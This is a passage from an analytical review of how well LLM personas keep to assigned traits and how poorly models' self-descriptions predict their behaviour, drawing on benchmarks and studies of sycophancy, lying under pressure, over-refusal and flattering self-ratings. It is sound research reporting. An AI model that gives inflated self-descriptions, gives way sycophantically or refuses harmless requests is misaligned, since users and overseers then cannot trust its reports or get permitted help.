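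The review had a real effect. Fourteen people covered 3,882 candidate tasks, and they sent 1,957 of them back for revision at least once.

### Scores for one trait and for several

Huang and colleagues tested 20 model configurations from eight providers. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, fully passing 84.7% of tasks. The table shows selected results as percentages.

| Model | One trait | Several traits | Overall |
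|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.4 | 64.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4 | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.1 | 40.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (no desktop app) | 64.8 | 36.4 | 50.5 |

The best models usually act on a trait that nobody has mentioned, even when it is a small detail in a long profile. The pass rates exclude runs that failed for technical reasons, which can overstate a model's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68.2% of its scored chat tasks, but only 59.2% if unfinished chats count as failures.

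The overall score also depends on which traits the benchmark covers. Interests such as hobbies, media, food and sport account for 1,404 of the 2,460 tasks, while the Big Five and health each account for a few dozen at most. The overall score of 84.7% therefore reflects whether a persona keeps to its tastes more than whether an anxious persona acts anxiously.

Tasks with several traits require the persona to show all of them in one piece of work. In one example, a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids error handling has to write code that reads a temperature log. The log has malformed lines, which make the model more likely to add the error handling that this programmer avoids. The checker counts comments, indentation spaces and error-handling blocks, and the code gets a full pass only if it matches all three traits.

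Weaker models' scores drop sharply on these tasks, by nearly 29 points for GPT-6 Luna. Huang and colleagues suggest that the traits compete for the model's attention. That may be so, but scores would drop a lot even without competition. A model that satisfies each of three independent requirements 80% of the time satisfies all three only 51% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that showing a drop beyond this would require matched versions of the same scenario, with one trait and with several, which the benchmark doesn't have.

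GPT-5.6 Luna met every requirement in 42.0% of these tasks and only some in another 41.3%, so most of its failures were partial. A developer who needs only one of the traits to hold would underestimate the model by relying on the full-pass rate.

The surface also seems to matter, though not for every trait. The median model passed 81.2% of food tasks in the survey and 49.3% in chat, where the other party pushes the persona towards choices that don't suit it. For personal values, the medians were 86.2% in the survey and 87.8% in chat. Personas seem to give up their food preferences under pressure more readily than their values. But the surfaces have different tasks, so these medians can't separate the effect of the surface from that of the task.

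### The same errand on four surfaces

For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues selected 140 single-trait scenarios that all six OpenAI configurations had completed on all four surfaces. The person and the errand stay the same, and only the medium changes. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that the strongest and weakest configurations passed.

| Model | Survey | Chat | Website | Desktop app | All four |
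|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 64.3 | 37.9 |

The two models look equally good on the survey but differ greatly on the other surfaces. A developer who chose between them by survey alone would have no reason to pay for Astra, and might regret choosing the cheaper model once the personas started using a website.

A persona has to pass four times to count in the last column, which makes a lower figure inevitable. If Astra's failures on the four surfaces were unrelated, it would pass all four in

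$$0.850 \times 0.857 \times 0.893 \times 0.800 \approx 52\%$$

of scenarios. If the failures coincided as far as possible, the figure would be 80%. The actual 64.3% lies in between, so some scenarios are harder for Astra than others wherever they take place. Few are hopeless, however: each of the six models failed on all four surfaces in only two to five of the 140 scenarios.

Averages also hide changes in individual scenarios. Astra's results for survey and chat are almost identical in total, yet they break down like this:

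| | Passes chat | Fails chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes survey** | 106 | 13 |
| **Fails survey** | 14 | 7 |

The totals differ by only one scenario (119 against 120), but 27 scenarios (19.3%) have different outcomes in the survey and in conversation. Predicting from the survey which personas would hold out in conversation would give the wrong answer for those 27.

The change of surface may not have caused all 27 switches, since repeating a task on the same surface can also change the result. Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark three times with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each model's pass rate on a surface had a standard deviation of at most 2 points. For individual tasks, agreement between two runs ranged from 74.3% to 92.0%, so up to about a quarter of outcomes changed between identical runs. Chat was the least repeatable surface. Astra was not part of this experiment and may be steadier,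 but chance could account for many of its switches. Chance also lowers the all-four scores. The 21-point gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's survey and app scores is much harder to attribute to chance.

The survey records choices, such as a curry over a lasagne, and never has the persona describe its diet. Any difference between the survey column and the others is therefore between two kinds of behaviour, not between what a persona says and what it does. Huang and colleagues write that a persona which readily declares vegetarian preferences in an interview may still pick animal products on a crowded grocery site. That is plausible, but their experiment includes no such interview.

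Failures in the desktop app are ambiguous for a different reason. The model works from an image of the screen and clicks on positions in it, so a misplaced click can put beef in the basket when the persona meant to choose tofu. But poor interface skill clearly doesn't explain the failures in at least one website task, in which a persona who distrusted social media had to choose apps for a new device's home screen. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every step but installed apps for photo-sharing and public feeds. GPT-6 Sol chose an encrypted notebook that keeps its data on the device and a weather tool that requests few permissions. The researchers picked this case after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

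The scorers also differ. A program compares survey answers with a key, while a language model decides whether the persona resisted pressure over several turns of chat. Some of the gap between survey and chat results may therefore come from a stricter test or a different scorer. The benchmark does not address whether real vegans would hold out as firmly as a persona that passes.

### When the model would have chosen the same anyway

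A model can also pass because the right choice happens to be its default. If it tends to pick the chickpea curry whichever persona it is playing, it passes the vegan's survey without using the profile. The audit for guessing won't detect this because it covers only strategies that ignore the content. Running each task again without a persona would detect it, but Huang and colleagues leave such baselines to future work.

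In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for fictional characters. They turned 40 stories and drama scripts into simulated worlds, had six models play the characters, and identified 3,846 moments at which a character made a consequential choice. They then replayed each moment with the persona removed, leaving the model only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated the original and replayed actions on a five-step scale of forcefulness, with giving way at the lowest step and threats, theft or deception at the highest. It also judged which steps fit the character's description.

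The main analysis covers the 2,824 moments involving characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were. Depending on the model, 80% to 86% of their actions suited the profile. But at about three quarters of the moments, the model's action without the persona would also have suited the profile. The character acted in keeping with the profile and differently from the model's default in only 7% to 18% of cases.

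Characters that did well in the interviews were not necessarily more influenced by their profiles when they made choices. The character Isolde puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and got full marks, but then backed away from a forceful act that her profile called for. The model also backed away from the act when it was run without her profile.

Two features of the method probably make the profile look weaker than it is. The scale is coarse, since one step, "press", was right at more than half of the moments and the judge could also accept a neighbouring step. The model without the persona could also read the story so far, including everything the character had done while the profile was in place.

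In other tasks, behaviour depends almost entirely on the profile. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports a simulation of clinical-trial screening with personas from different professional groups. The association between a persona's group and its review priority was 0.928 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Without the persona descriptions, it fell to 0.063. So a developer can't subtract a fixed share of "default" behaviour from every score, and has to measure that share by running the same task without a persona.

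Another way to expose a default is to give the same task to personas with opposite traits. Li and colleagues did this in the 400-trial experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.5%. For each of ten habits, such as politeness or commenting code, five personas had one value and five had the opposite, in each of four environments. A model that was always polite would get only half marks for politeness, because it would fail with the five rude personas.

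This design shows where the model's default behaviour overrides the profile. In the desktop app, Opus 4.8 failed to make any of the five impolite personas behave impolitely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.2% overall but failed with all 20 personas who were supposed to ramble. Because a high average can hide such failures, someone who needs a rude customer or a long-winded patient should test for that trait specifically.

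A persona should also leave out a trait when it is irrelevant. *PairPref* (2026) tests this in a related field, assistants that remember a user's preferences. It pairs a request to which a stored preference applies with one to which it doesn't. When Claude Opus 5 picked from a list of answers, it got both requests right in 66.4% of pairs. When it wrote its own answers, that fell to 9.3%, because it used the preference for both requests in 88.7% of pairs. AgentPersonaBench tests for traits only where they should matter, so a vegan persona that brought up animal welfare while booking a taxi would probably not be penalised.

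## How well self-described traits predict behaviour

Developers would save a lot of work if a persona's self-ratings predicted its behaviour, because a questionnaire is much easier to run than a mock shop. In people, the natural comparison, self-ratings predict behaviour less well than one might expect.

### What questionnaires predict in people

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Chinese people. They went to 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those who replied said no.

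The letter and the visit didn't test quite the same thing, though. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk at the desk. The letter was also about Chinese guests in general, while the clerk saw a particular couple with a white professor.

Walter Mischel concluded in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that scores on personality questionnaires seldom correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation, which leaves over 90% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit for the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour lower, at about 0.2.

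Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anybody. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over many days, it became much more predictable, and questionnaires predicted the averages better than they predicted single acts. A standard formula shows why:

$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Here $r_1$ is the questionnaire's correlation with behaviour on one occasion, $\rho$ is the correlation between behaviour on any two occasions, and $r_k$ is the questionnaire's correlation with average behaviour over *k* occasions. If $r_1$ and $\rho$ are both 0.2, averaging over ten occasions raises the correlation to 0.38. Each additional occasion helps less, and the correlation never exceeds 0.45. Averaging removes the effects of temporary circumstances, such as a bad night's sleep, but it can't improve the questionnaire.

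*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that Big Five scores predict outcomes such as mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. This may be because these outcomes reflect a person's behaviour over many occasions.

Laboratory tasks have the same weakness as single acts. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* compares two risk questionnaires with two tasks, a balloon-pumping game and a choice between gambles. The questionnaires correlated at 0.69 with each other, but the tasks correlated at only 0.21 with each other and at 0.08 to 0.14 with the questionnaires. When two tasks for the same trait correlate this weakly, we can't expect either to correlate strongly with a questionnaire.

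*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* discusses two reasons for such results. A task captures a few minutes of behaviour, while a questionnaire covers weeks or years. Psychologists also designed many of these tasks to affect everyone similarly, so people's scores differ too little to correlate strongly with other measures. The study used a stop-signal task, which measures how well people hold back a response, and most of its exploratory comparisons with questionnaire scores pointed to no relationship.

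Tasks also tend to measure how well people can do when they try, whereas questionnaires ask what they usually do. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* mentions this difference when discussing a finding from low-income French schools, where questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a behavioural task did, contrary to researchers' expectations.

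Self-described traits predict behaviour slightly better when the task is closer to the trait. *Decomposing Self-Control* found a correlation of 0.19 between self-reported self-control and a task in which participants had to keep going despite unpleasantness, temptation and distraction. Conventional tests of self-control, such as anagrams, showed no significant relationship with self-reports.

### How much agreement to expect from a persona

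These figures suggest a rough standard for a large and varied group of personas. If each persona fills in a broad trait questionnaire and then does a single task, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 would match people. Averaging over ten or more well-chosen tasks should raise it to around 0.4. People's stated intentions to do one specific thing correlate at about 0.47 with whether they do it, according to Kocielnik and colleagues' review of the human evidence, so personas should do about as well when asked about the specific behaviour being tested. Correlations near zero on all of these measures would be a failure by human standards.

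This standard suits traits that come in degrees, such as thrift, but is far too lax for absolute ones, such as a vegan diet. Developers who use personas as controlled test cases may also want much more consistency than humans show, because the profile is the only thing they deliberately vary.

Detecting a weak correlation between self-described traits and behaviour takes a large sample. If the true correlation is 0.2, it is hard to distinguish from zero with 30 personas, and a researcher would need about 190 for an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from a handful of personas is therefore weak evidence that self-described traits don't predict behaviour.

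### The Personality Illusion

Much of the later work on language models starts from an experiment in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). It tested 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to large models such as Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model completed a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals), then did tasks adapted from psychology.

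| Behaviour | What the model had to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Match names or words for two social groups with attributes such as "good" and "bad" | Strength of the preference |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions, state its confidence, then review the answer and state its confidence again | Match between confidence and accuracy; match between the two confidence ratings |
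| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user has expressed the opposite view | Whether it switches |

Han and colleagues ran each model through the full procedure 27 times, combining three general system prompts, three randomness settings and three repeats. They then checked whether a model's self-ratings and behaviour varied together as research on people suggests they should. For example, more self-regulation should go with less risk-taking, and more agreeableness with more sycophancy.

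About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone should produce about 5%, so the ratings and the behaviour were probably somewhat related. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Qwen3-235B was the only model whose confidence interval lay entirely above 50%, with 82% of the links running in the same direction as in humans. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%. Even if none of the 12 models had any real agreement with the human pattern, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one interval lying entirely above 50%. Luck is a less convincing explanation because the larger models generally scored higher, but a single result needs to be replicated.

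The main comparison also covers a narrow range of self-ratings. It uses 27 sets of answers from the same model, which rates itself as roughly equally agreeable every time, whereas a human study compares different people, some far more agreeable than others. Han and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Big Five self-ratings about 40% less variable. If self-ratings hardly vary, one would expect only a weak link with behaviour, even if the ratings were accurate.

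Assigning a persona gets around this problem because it can change the self-rating substantially. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable in one experiment and to be good at self-regulation in another. They then used logistic regression to test whether the models' scores predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. In the agreeableness experiment, the coefficient for self-rated agreeableness on the questionnaire was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 ($e^{3.95}$). The coefficient for sycophancy, measured in moral dilemmas, was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and is indistinguishable from no effect.

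The fuller results, from three ways of writing the personas, are slightly less clear-cut. The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant in at least one version. The self-regulation persona raised self-rated self-regulation in all three versions but had no significant effect on risk-taking in any of them.

These results are good evidence that a persona can change a self-report without changing a particular behaviour. They are weaker evidence about behaviour in general, because they cover only two tasks, which Han and colleagues chose for having shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the first experiment. Being agreeable also doesn't obviously require someone to change her mind about a moral dilemma because a stranger disagrees. She might disagree more kindly instead, which the task doesn't measure.

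### Findings about the model's default character

The 24% and 52% figures are for a model's **default character**, which is how it describes itself and behaves when it has no assigned persona. Several large studies since then have also examined this default character, so their results apply only partly to simulated customers and patients. Unlike a model answering for itself, a model playing a thrifty nurse has a description of the character in its prompt.

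Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questionnaire to the behaviour as closely as they could. They rewrote statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should do so. For each of 155 such statements, a language model wrote 16 situations in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each situation, which left 2,262. Ten others then chose the action they preferred.

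Taubenfeld and colleagues then compared how strongly each of 25 models endorsed the statements with what it advised in the situations. They based the comparison on situations where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because clear-cut situations reveal little about a model's disposition. In one clear-cut situation, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people would wait, so advice to wait is little evidence that a model is as cautious as it says. Similarly, a model that generally recommends seeing the other person's point of view doesn't contradict itself by advising against it when that point of view is plainly harmful.

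The self-ratings predicted the models' advice poorly. All 25 models put themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because people were also fairly evenly split in these situations, and the middle of a seven-point scale doesn't necessarily correspond to 50% of choices. The rankings are better evidence, because models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice than models that rated themselves lower. For some traits, an individual model even tended to act less in line with the statements it endorsed more strongly.

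Giving advice is different from acting, and a cautious person might well tell a friend to book the trip. The models also had to recommend exactly one option in no more than two sentences, which ruled out the hedged reply that many of them would normally give.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested what a model's description of itself is about. They measured 12 model configurations on nine sets of tests for behaviours such as sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. Each set had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an academic subject, and the measure was how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. The models then predicted their own rates.

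| What the prediction came from | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
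| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The second row does no better than the third and fourth, which suggests that models have no special knowledge of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the self-descriptions mostly reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking about the model itself did consistently make the answers more flattering. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the same question concerned AI agents in general.

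The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the finding isn't limited to the older systems that Han and colleagues used. There was no clear evidence that these stronger models described themselves more accurately than the smaller ones. The difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17.

A persona's profile should make the model less likely to default to a nice AI assistant's answers, but only on matters the profile covers. If someone asks a simulated nurse how she would react to a rude shop worker and her profile says nothing about conflict, the model may well answer as the assistant would.

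### Asking about one specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that asking about broad traits was part of the problem. They instead used questions based on the **theory of planned behaviour**, according to which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. These questions name the act and the setting. For example, the researchers would ask the model whether it intends to turn the cards over carefully in this particular game, rather than whether it is cautious. Naming both also addresses the mismatch in LaPiere's letters.

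The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire, along with tasks similar to those in the earlier study. For each task, one version of the specific questionnaire described a policy, such as sticking to one's own judgement, and another described an alternative, such as deferring to others when uncertain. The models did the tasks either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one with no record of their answers.

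| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | How well the behaviour repeated between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours at 0.40 on average, close to the human figure for intentions. No Big Five trait exceeded 0.07 on any of them. The choice of questionnaire therefore matters a great deal, and part of the gap in earlier studies may come from asking about traits that predict specific acts poorly in anyone.

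But the sycophancy result shows how misleading the same-conversation figure can be. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 hardly ever gave way to the other person's opinion when the questionnaire was still in view, but did so in most cases without it. The models had taken the questions as a hint about how to behave, although nobody had told them to. A developer who interviews a persona about its traits and then tests it in the same conversation could easily end up measuring the effect of the interview.

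Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link overall between self-described traits and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B, the exception in the 2025 study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14, and its Big Five ratings predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation. Although the two studies used different methods, these results give little reason to treat Qwen3-235B as a special case.

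Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation for implicit bias as a sign that models trained to express unbiased views keep their stereotyped associations. That may be right, but the scoring could also contribute. The researchers reversed the sign of the behaviour score depending on which policy the questionnaire described. A model that always prefers the unbiased policy in the questionnaire and always shows the same bias in the task could therefore produce a strong negative correlation.

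### Testing the instruments

Researchers have found a gap between self-description and behaviour for personality, values and morality. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists a series of these studies and notes that each measures the gap in a newly designed setting. A sceptic could therefore argue that the settings are to blame, since human personality terms may not fit language models, or the tasks may be too unreliable or too far removed from the traits.

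Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a questionnaire without the human terms. Its 300 items covered things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers fell into five stable groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Then 151 people rated a sample of these replies on the same five qualities.

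The models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Guardedness was the most informative case, because people saw clear differences between the models but the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

The experiment also allows a check on whether unreliable measurement explains the result. If a score has reliability $r_{yy}$ (the correlation one would expect between two equally good measurements of the same thing), even a perfect predictor can correlate with it at no more than

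$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{yy}}$$

For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62, which would have allowed a correlation of almost 0.8. For verbosity, the reliability was only 0.31, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 was fairly close. Verbosity was the one quality on which the models seemed to describe themselves with some accuracy, although their self-ratings didn't predict how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12). These estimates are rough because there were only 25 models. Still, neither borrowed vocabulary nor noisy ratings can account for the result on guardedness.

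Contreras found that models' self-ratings of responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' scores but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The difference was only just significant. If it is real, LLM judges can agree with a model's self-description when people do not, so using them to check self-reports could mislead researchers.

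In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) set out to answer the objection that the tasks are too remote from the traits. They wrote short situations, each aimed at one narrow facet of the Big Five, in which the participant gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra to pay for something, and then explains it. Chinese volunteers did these tasks and filled in a personality questionnaire. Yang and colleagues revised or replaced any task that didn't correlate significantly with its facet, and after three rounds they had 11 tasks with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. Repeated selection tends to inflate such correlations, so they would probably be somewhat weaker in a new group of volunteers. Even so, these tasks correlate with the traits in people, which may not be true of a card game borrowed from another study.

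To measure the gap, the researchers put the self-reports and the behaviour on the same five-point scale and averaged the squared differences over the five traits:

$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2$$

$K_i$ is the score for trait *i* from the questionnaire and $D_i$ is the score from the decisions. The volunteers had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap, and MiniMax M2.5 had one of 2.17. The smallest gap, 0.189, belonged to a tiny Qwen model whose self-description and behaviour matched because both stayed near the middle of the scale on nearly everything. A small gap is therefore evidence of consistency only if the scores also vary.

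In most of the large gaps, the model rated itself more favourably than it behaved. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08 for neuroticism, close to the lowest possible score, but its decisions scored 3.39. For conscientiousness, it rated itself 4.97 and its decisions scored 3.76. People showed almost no such bias on average, partly because the researchers had calibrated the behaviour scores to the human questionnaire results.

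### What an assigned persona changes

The evidence so far is mostly about models answering for themselves. Yang and colleagues also gave the models personas, with a target score of 4 on a trait for the high version and 2 for the low one. For 12 of the 14 models, behaviour was further from the target than the self-report was, although the difference was negligible for one of the 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target by an average of 0.31 points in the questionnaire and 0.54 in its decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed by 0.12 and 0.55.

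The low personas changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour a great deal. Without a persona, its decisions scored between 2.61 and 4.27 on the five traits. If it had behaved the same way with the low personas, it would have missed their targets by about 1.36 points on average, but it missed by only 0.34. The effect of the high personas is less clear. The model missed their targets by 0.73 points, almost exactly the 0.75 expected if its behaviour had not changed, but it could also have missed by that much by overshooting them.

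These results are more encouraging than those of Han and colleagues, and the closer tasks and newer models could both have contributed. They also fit the results of AgentPersonaBench, where the best models usually acted on traits that nobody had mentioned. A method that scores self-reports and behaviour on the same six facets has also produced higher correlations than most of the studies here did.

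Kocielnik and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 30 characters who varied in background, occupation and personality. The characters generally made the models' stated intentions more stable across conversations. But they didn't create a link between intentions and behaviour in separate conversations for any model that had lacked one. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The results probably differ from Yang and colleagues' because these characters weren't written to be high or low on the behaviours being tested. A description of a retired geologist doesn't establish how readily she gives in to social pressure, so the model could state one intention and act differently without contradicting the profile.

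Training probably accounts for part of what remains. Developers train models to be helpful and even-tempered, and a persona has to overcome that training. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that in situations where people were evenly split, a model that answered 20 times gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. The same training could also explain the flattering self-descriptions in several of these studies, if it shaped how models talk about themselves more than how they act. This explanation fits the evidence but hasn't been tested directly, because none of the experiments compared otherwise identical models with and without that training on the behavioural tasks.

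The behaviour can still be changed after training. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) describes experiments that altered traits by changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Strengthening conscientiousness improved the model's handling of responsibility and teamwork, while strengthening extraversion made it more expressive and worse at managing details. Both changes are broadly what human research would predict. The model can evidently produce behaviour that fits the trait, so when a persona in the prompt fails, the description may have too little influence when the model chooses what to do.

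A simple intervention by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Before each decision, they had the model state its traits, identify which ones were relevant to the situation, and plan an action that fitted them. This reduced the gap for 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a smaller comparison, reminding the model of its persona produced most of the same improvement. Developers can use such a reminder to improve how personas behave, but they should keep it when they deploy the personas, because passing a test with the reminder is no evidence of how a persona behaves without it.

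## Opposite failures in simulated patients and counselling clients

In a psychiatric interview, the facts about a simulated patient should stay the same whatever the interviewer asks, including when the low mood began, which medicines the patient takes and whether the patient has a plan for suicide. How much of this the patient reveals, and how willingly, should depend on the interviewer.

Both kinds of failure are easy to recognise when simulated patients are used for training. If the patient's facts change mid-interview, a trainee who takes a careful history ends up with a wrong one, and the teacher can't mark it fairly. A patient whose behaviour never changes responds the same way to a trainee who bullies them as to one who listens.

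*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a statistical model fitted to transcripts of nearly 2,000 hours of real psychotherapy. The model estimates how a therapist's empathy and exploratory questions change a patient's openness, and a simulated patient uses those estimates to set how much it discloses at each turn. In 80 sessions with 20 clinicians and trainees, disclosure rose with empathy and exploration, partly because the patient was designed to respond that way. Exploration accounted for most of the effect. A comparison patient that had only a prompt showed no change in disclosure, whatever the therapist did. This second result is more informative because most developers build personas with only a prompt.

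### Clients who agree too easily

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking or smoking. A simulated client who agrees to change after a few pleasant remarks gives counsellors poor practice at this. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, found that earlier simulated clients often agreed this easily. They also changed for reasons that weren't theirs, abandoned beliefs in their profiles, and accepted plans that didn't match their supposed preferences.

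Each profile in this study contains background facts, a reason that could motivate the client to change, beliefs that hinder change, plans the client would accept, and a receptivity level from 1 (resists nearly everything) to 5 (very open). The researchers took the profiles from transcripts of 86 counselling sessions. Their method adds three controls that operate before the model writes each reply.

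**State tracking** records which stage of change the client has reached. A client who denies the problem begins to consider change only when the counsellor mentions the reason for change given in the profile, and begins to plan only when the counsellor has addressed the beliefs that prevent it. For example, if a smoker's reason for quitting is to keep up with his daughter, a lecture on lung disease does not make him consider it.

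**Action selection** decides what kind of reply comes next, such as denying, downplaying, blaming someone else or giving information. For each action, the system averages the probability the language model estimates from the conversation with how often clients in the same state and with the same receptivity took that action in the transcripts. It then draws an action at random according to these averages. If the model gives denial a probability of 10%, but unreceptive clients in the transcripts denied the problem 50% of the time, the simulated client has a 30% chance of denying it. This offsets some of the model's tendency to agree.

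**Information selection** picks the part of the profile that the reply may use, which prevents the client from reciting the whole profile when asked a simple question. For example, an explanation might need one fact about the client's job, while a denial needs none of the profile.

The strongest comparison client had the profile and a description of every action in its prompt, but none of these controls. According to GPT-4, its persona matched the original in 67% of sessions, slightly less than the full method's 71%. Experts then rated how receptive each of four clients seemed at assigned receptivity levels of 1, 3 and 5.

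| | Assigned 1 | Assigned 3 | Assigned 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and actions in the prompt | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Full method | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The client with only a prompt received the highest possible rating even when its profile specified that it should resist. Each figure is an average of only eight ratings, but the gap in the first column is very large.

The 67% probably overstates how well this client kept to its profile. Experts also scored how well the clients matched their personas, from 1 to 5, and gave this one 2.65, compared with 3.33 for the full method and 4.72 for the people in the original sessions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the client failed to behave like its persona than that it kept to its profile. The experts were co-authors of the paper, and the people in the original sessions were mostly actors in demonstration videos.

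Controls that stop simulated clients from agreeing too soon can make them more stubborn than their profiles call for. Clients with an assigned receptivity of 5 reached only 4.3, which the researchers attribute to the strict rule about motivation. Under that rule, even a willing client stays in denial if the counsellor never finds the right reason.

These results come from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. When the researchers switched to GPT-4o, the prompt-only client's persona match rose from 67% to 72%, while the correlation between its receptivity and the original client's hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.35. The better model improved factual consistency more than behavioural consistency, but GPT-4o is also old now.

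### Two failures with names

The receptivity test changed the client's profile and kept the counsellor's instructions the same. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the profile and changes the interviewer. It also names the two failures and states formal conditions for them.

Let $T$ be the clinical facts in the profile and $C(r)$ the set of clinical claims in a reply $r$. The notation $T \models c$ means that the profile supports claim $c$ at the same level of detail. Two interviewers, $a$ and $b$, take different approaches to the same patient after the same opening conversation. $D$ is what the patient is ready to disclose, and $B$ is how the patient behaves.

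A patient is **faithful but rigid** if every claim is true to the profile and both interviewers get essentially the same treatment:

$$T \models c \;\text{ for all } c \in C(r^{a}) \cup C(r^{b}), \qquad (D^{a}, B^{a}) \approx (D^{b}, B^{b})$$

A patient is **adaptive but vulnerable** if the interviewers get different treatment, but at least one reply contains a claim that the profile doesn't support:

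$$(D^{a}, B^{a}) \neq (D^{b}, B^{b}), \qquad T \not\models c \;\text{ for some } c \in C(r^{a}) \cup C(r^{b})$$

The formula's condition for rigidity should also require that the difference between the interviewers warranted a change. A patient who refuses to discuss an assault with either interviewer may be keeping a reasonable boundary. A patient can also have both faults, inventing symptoms while treating everyone alike.

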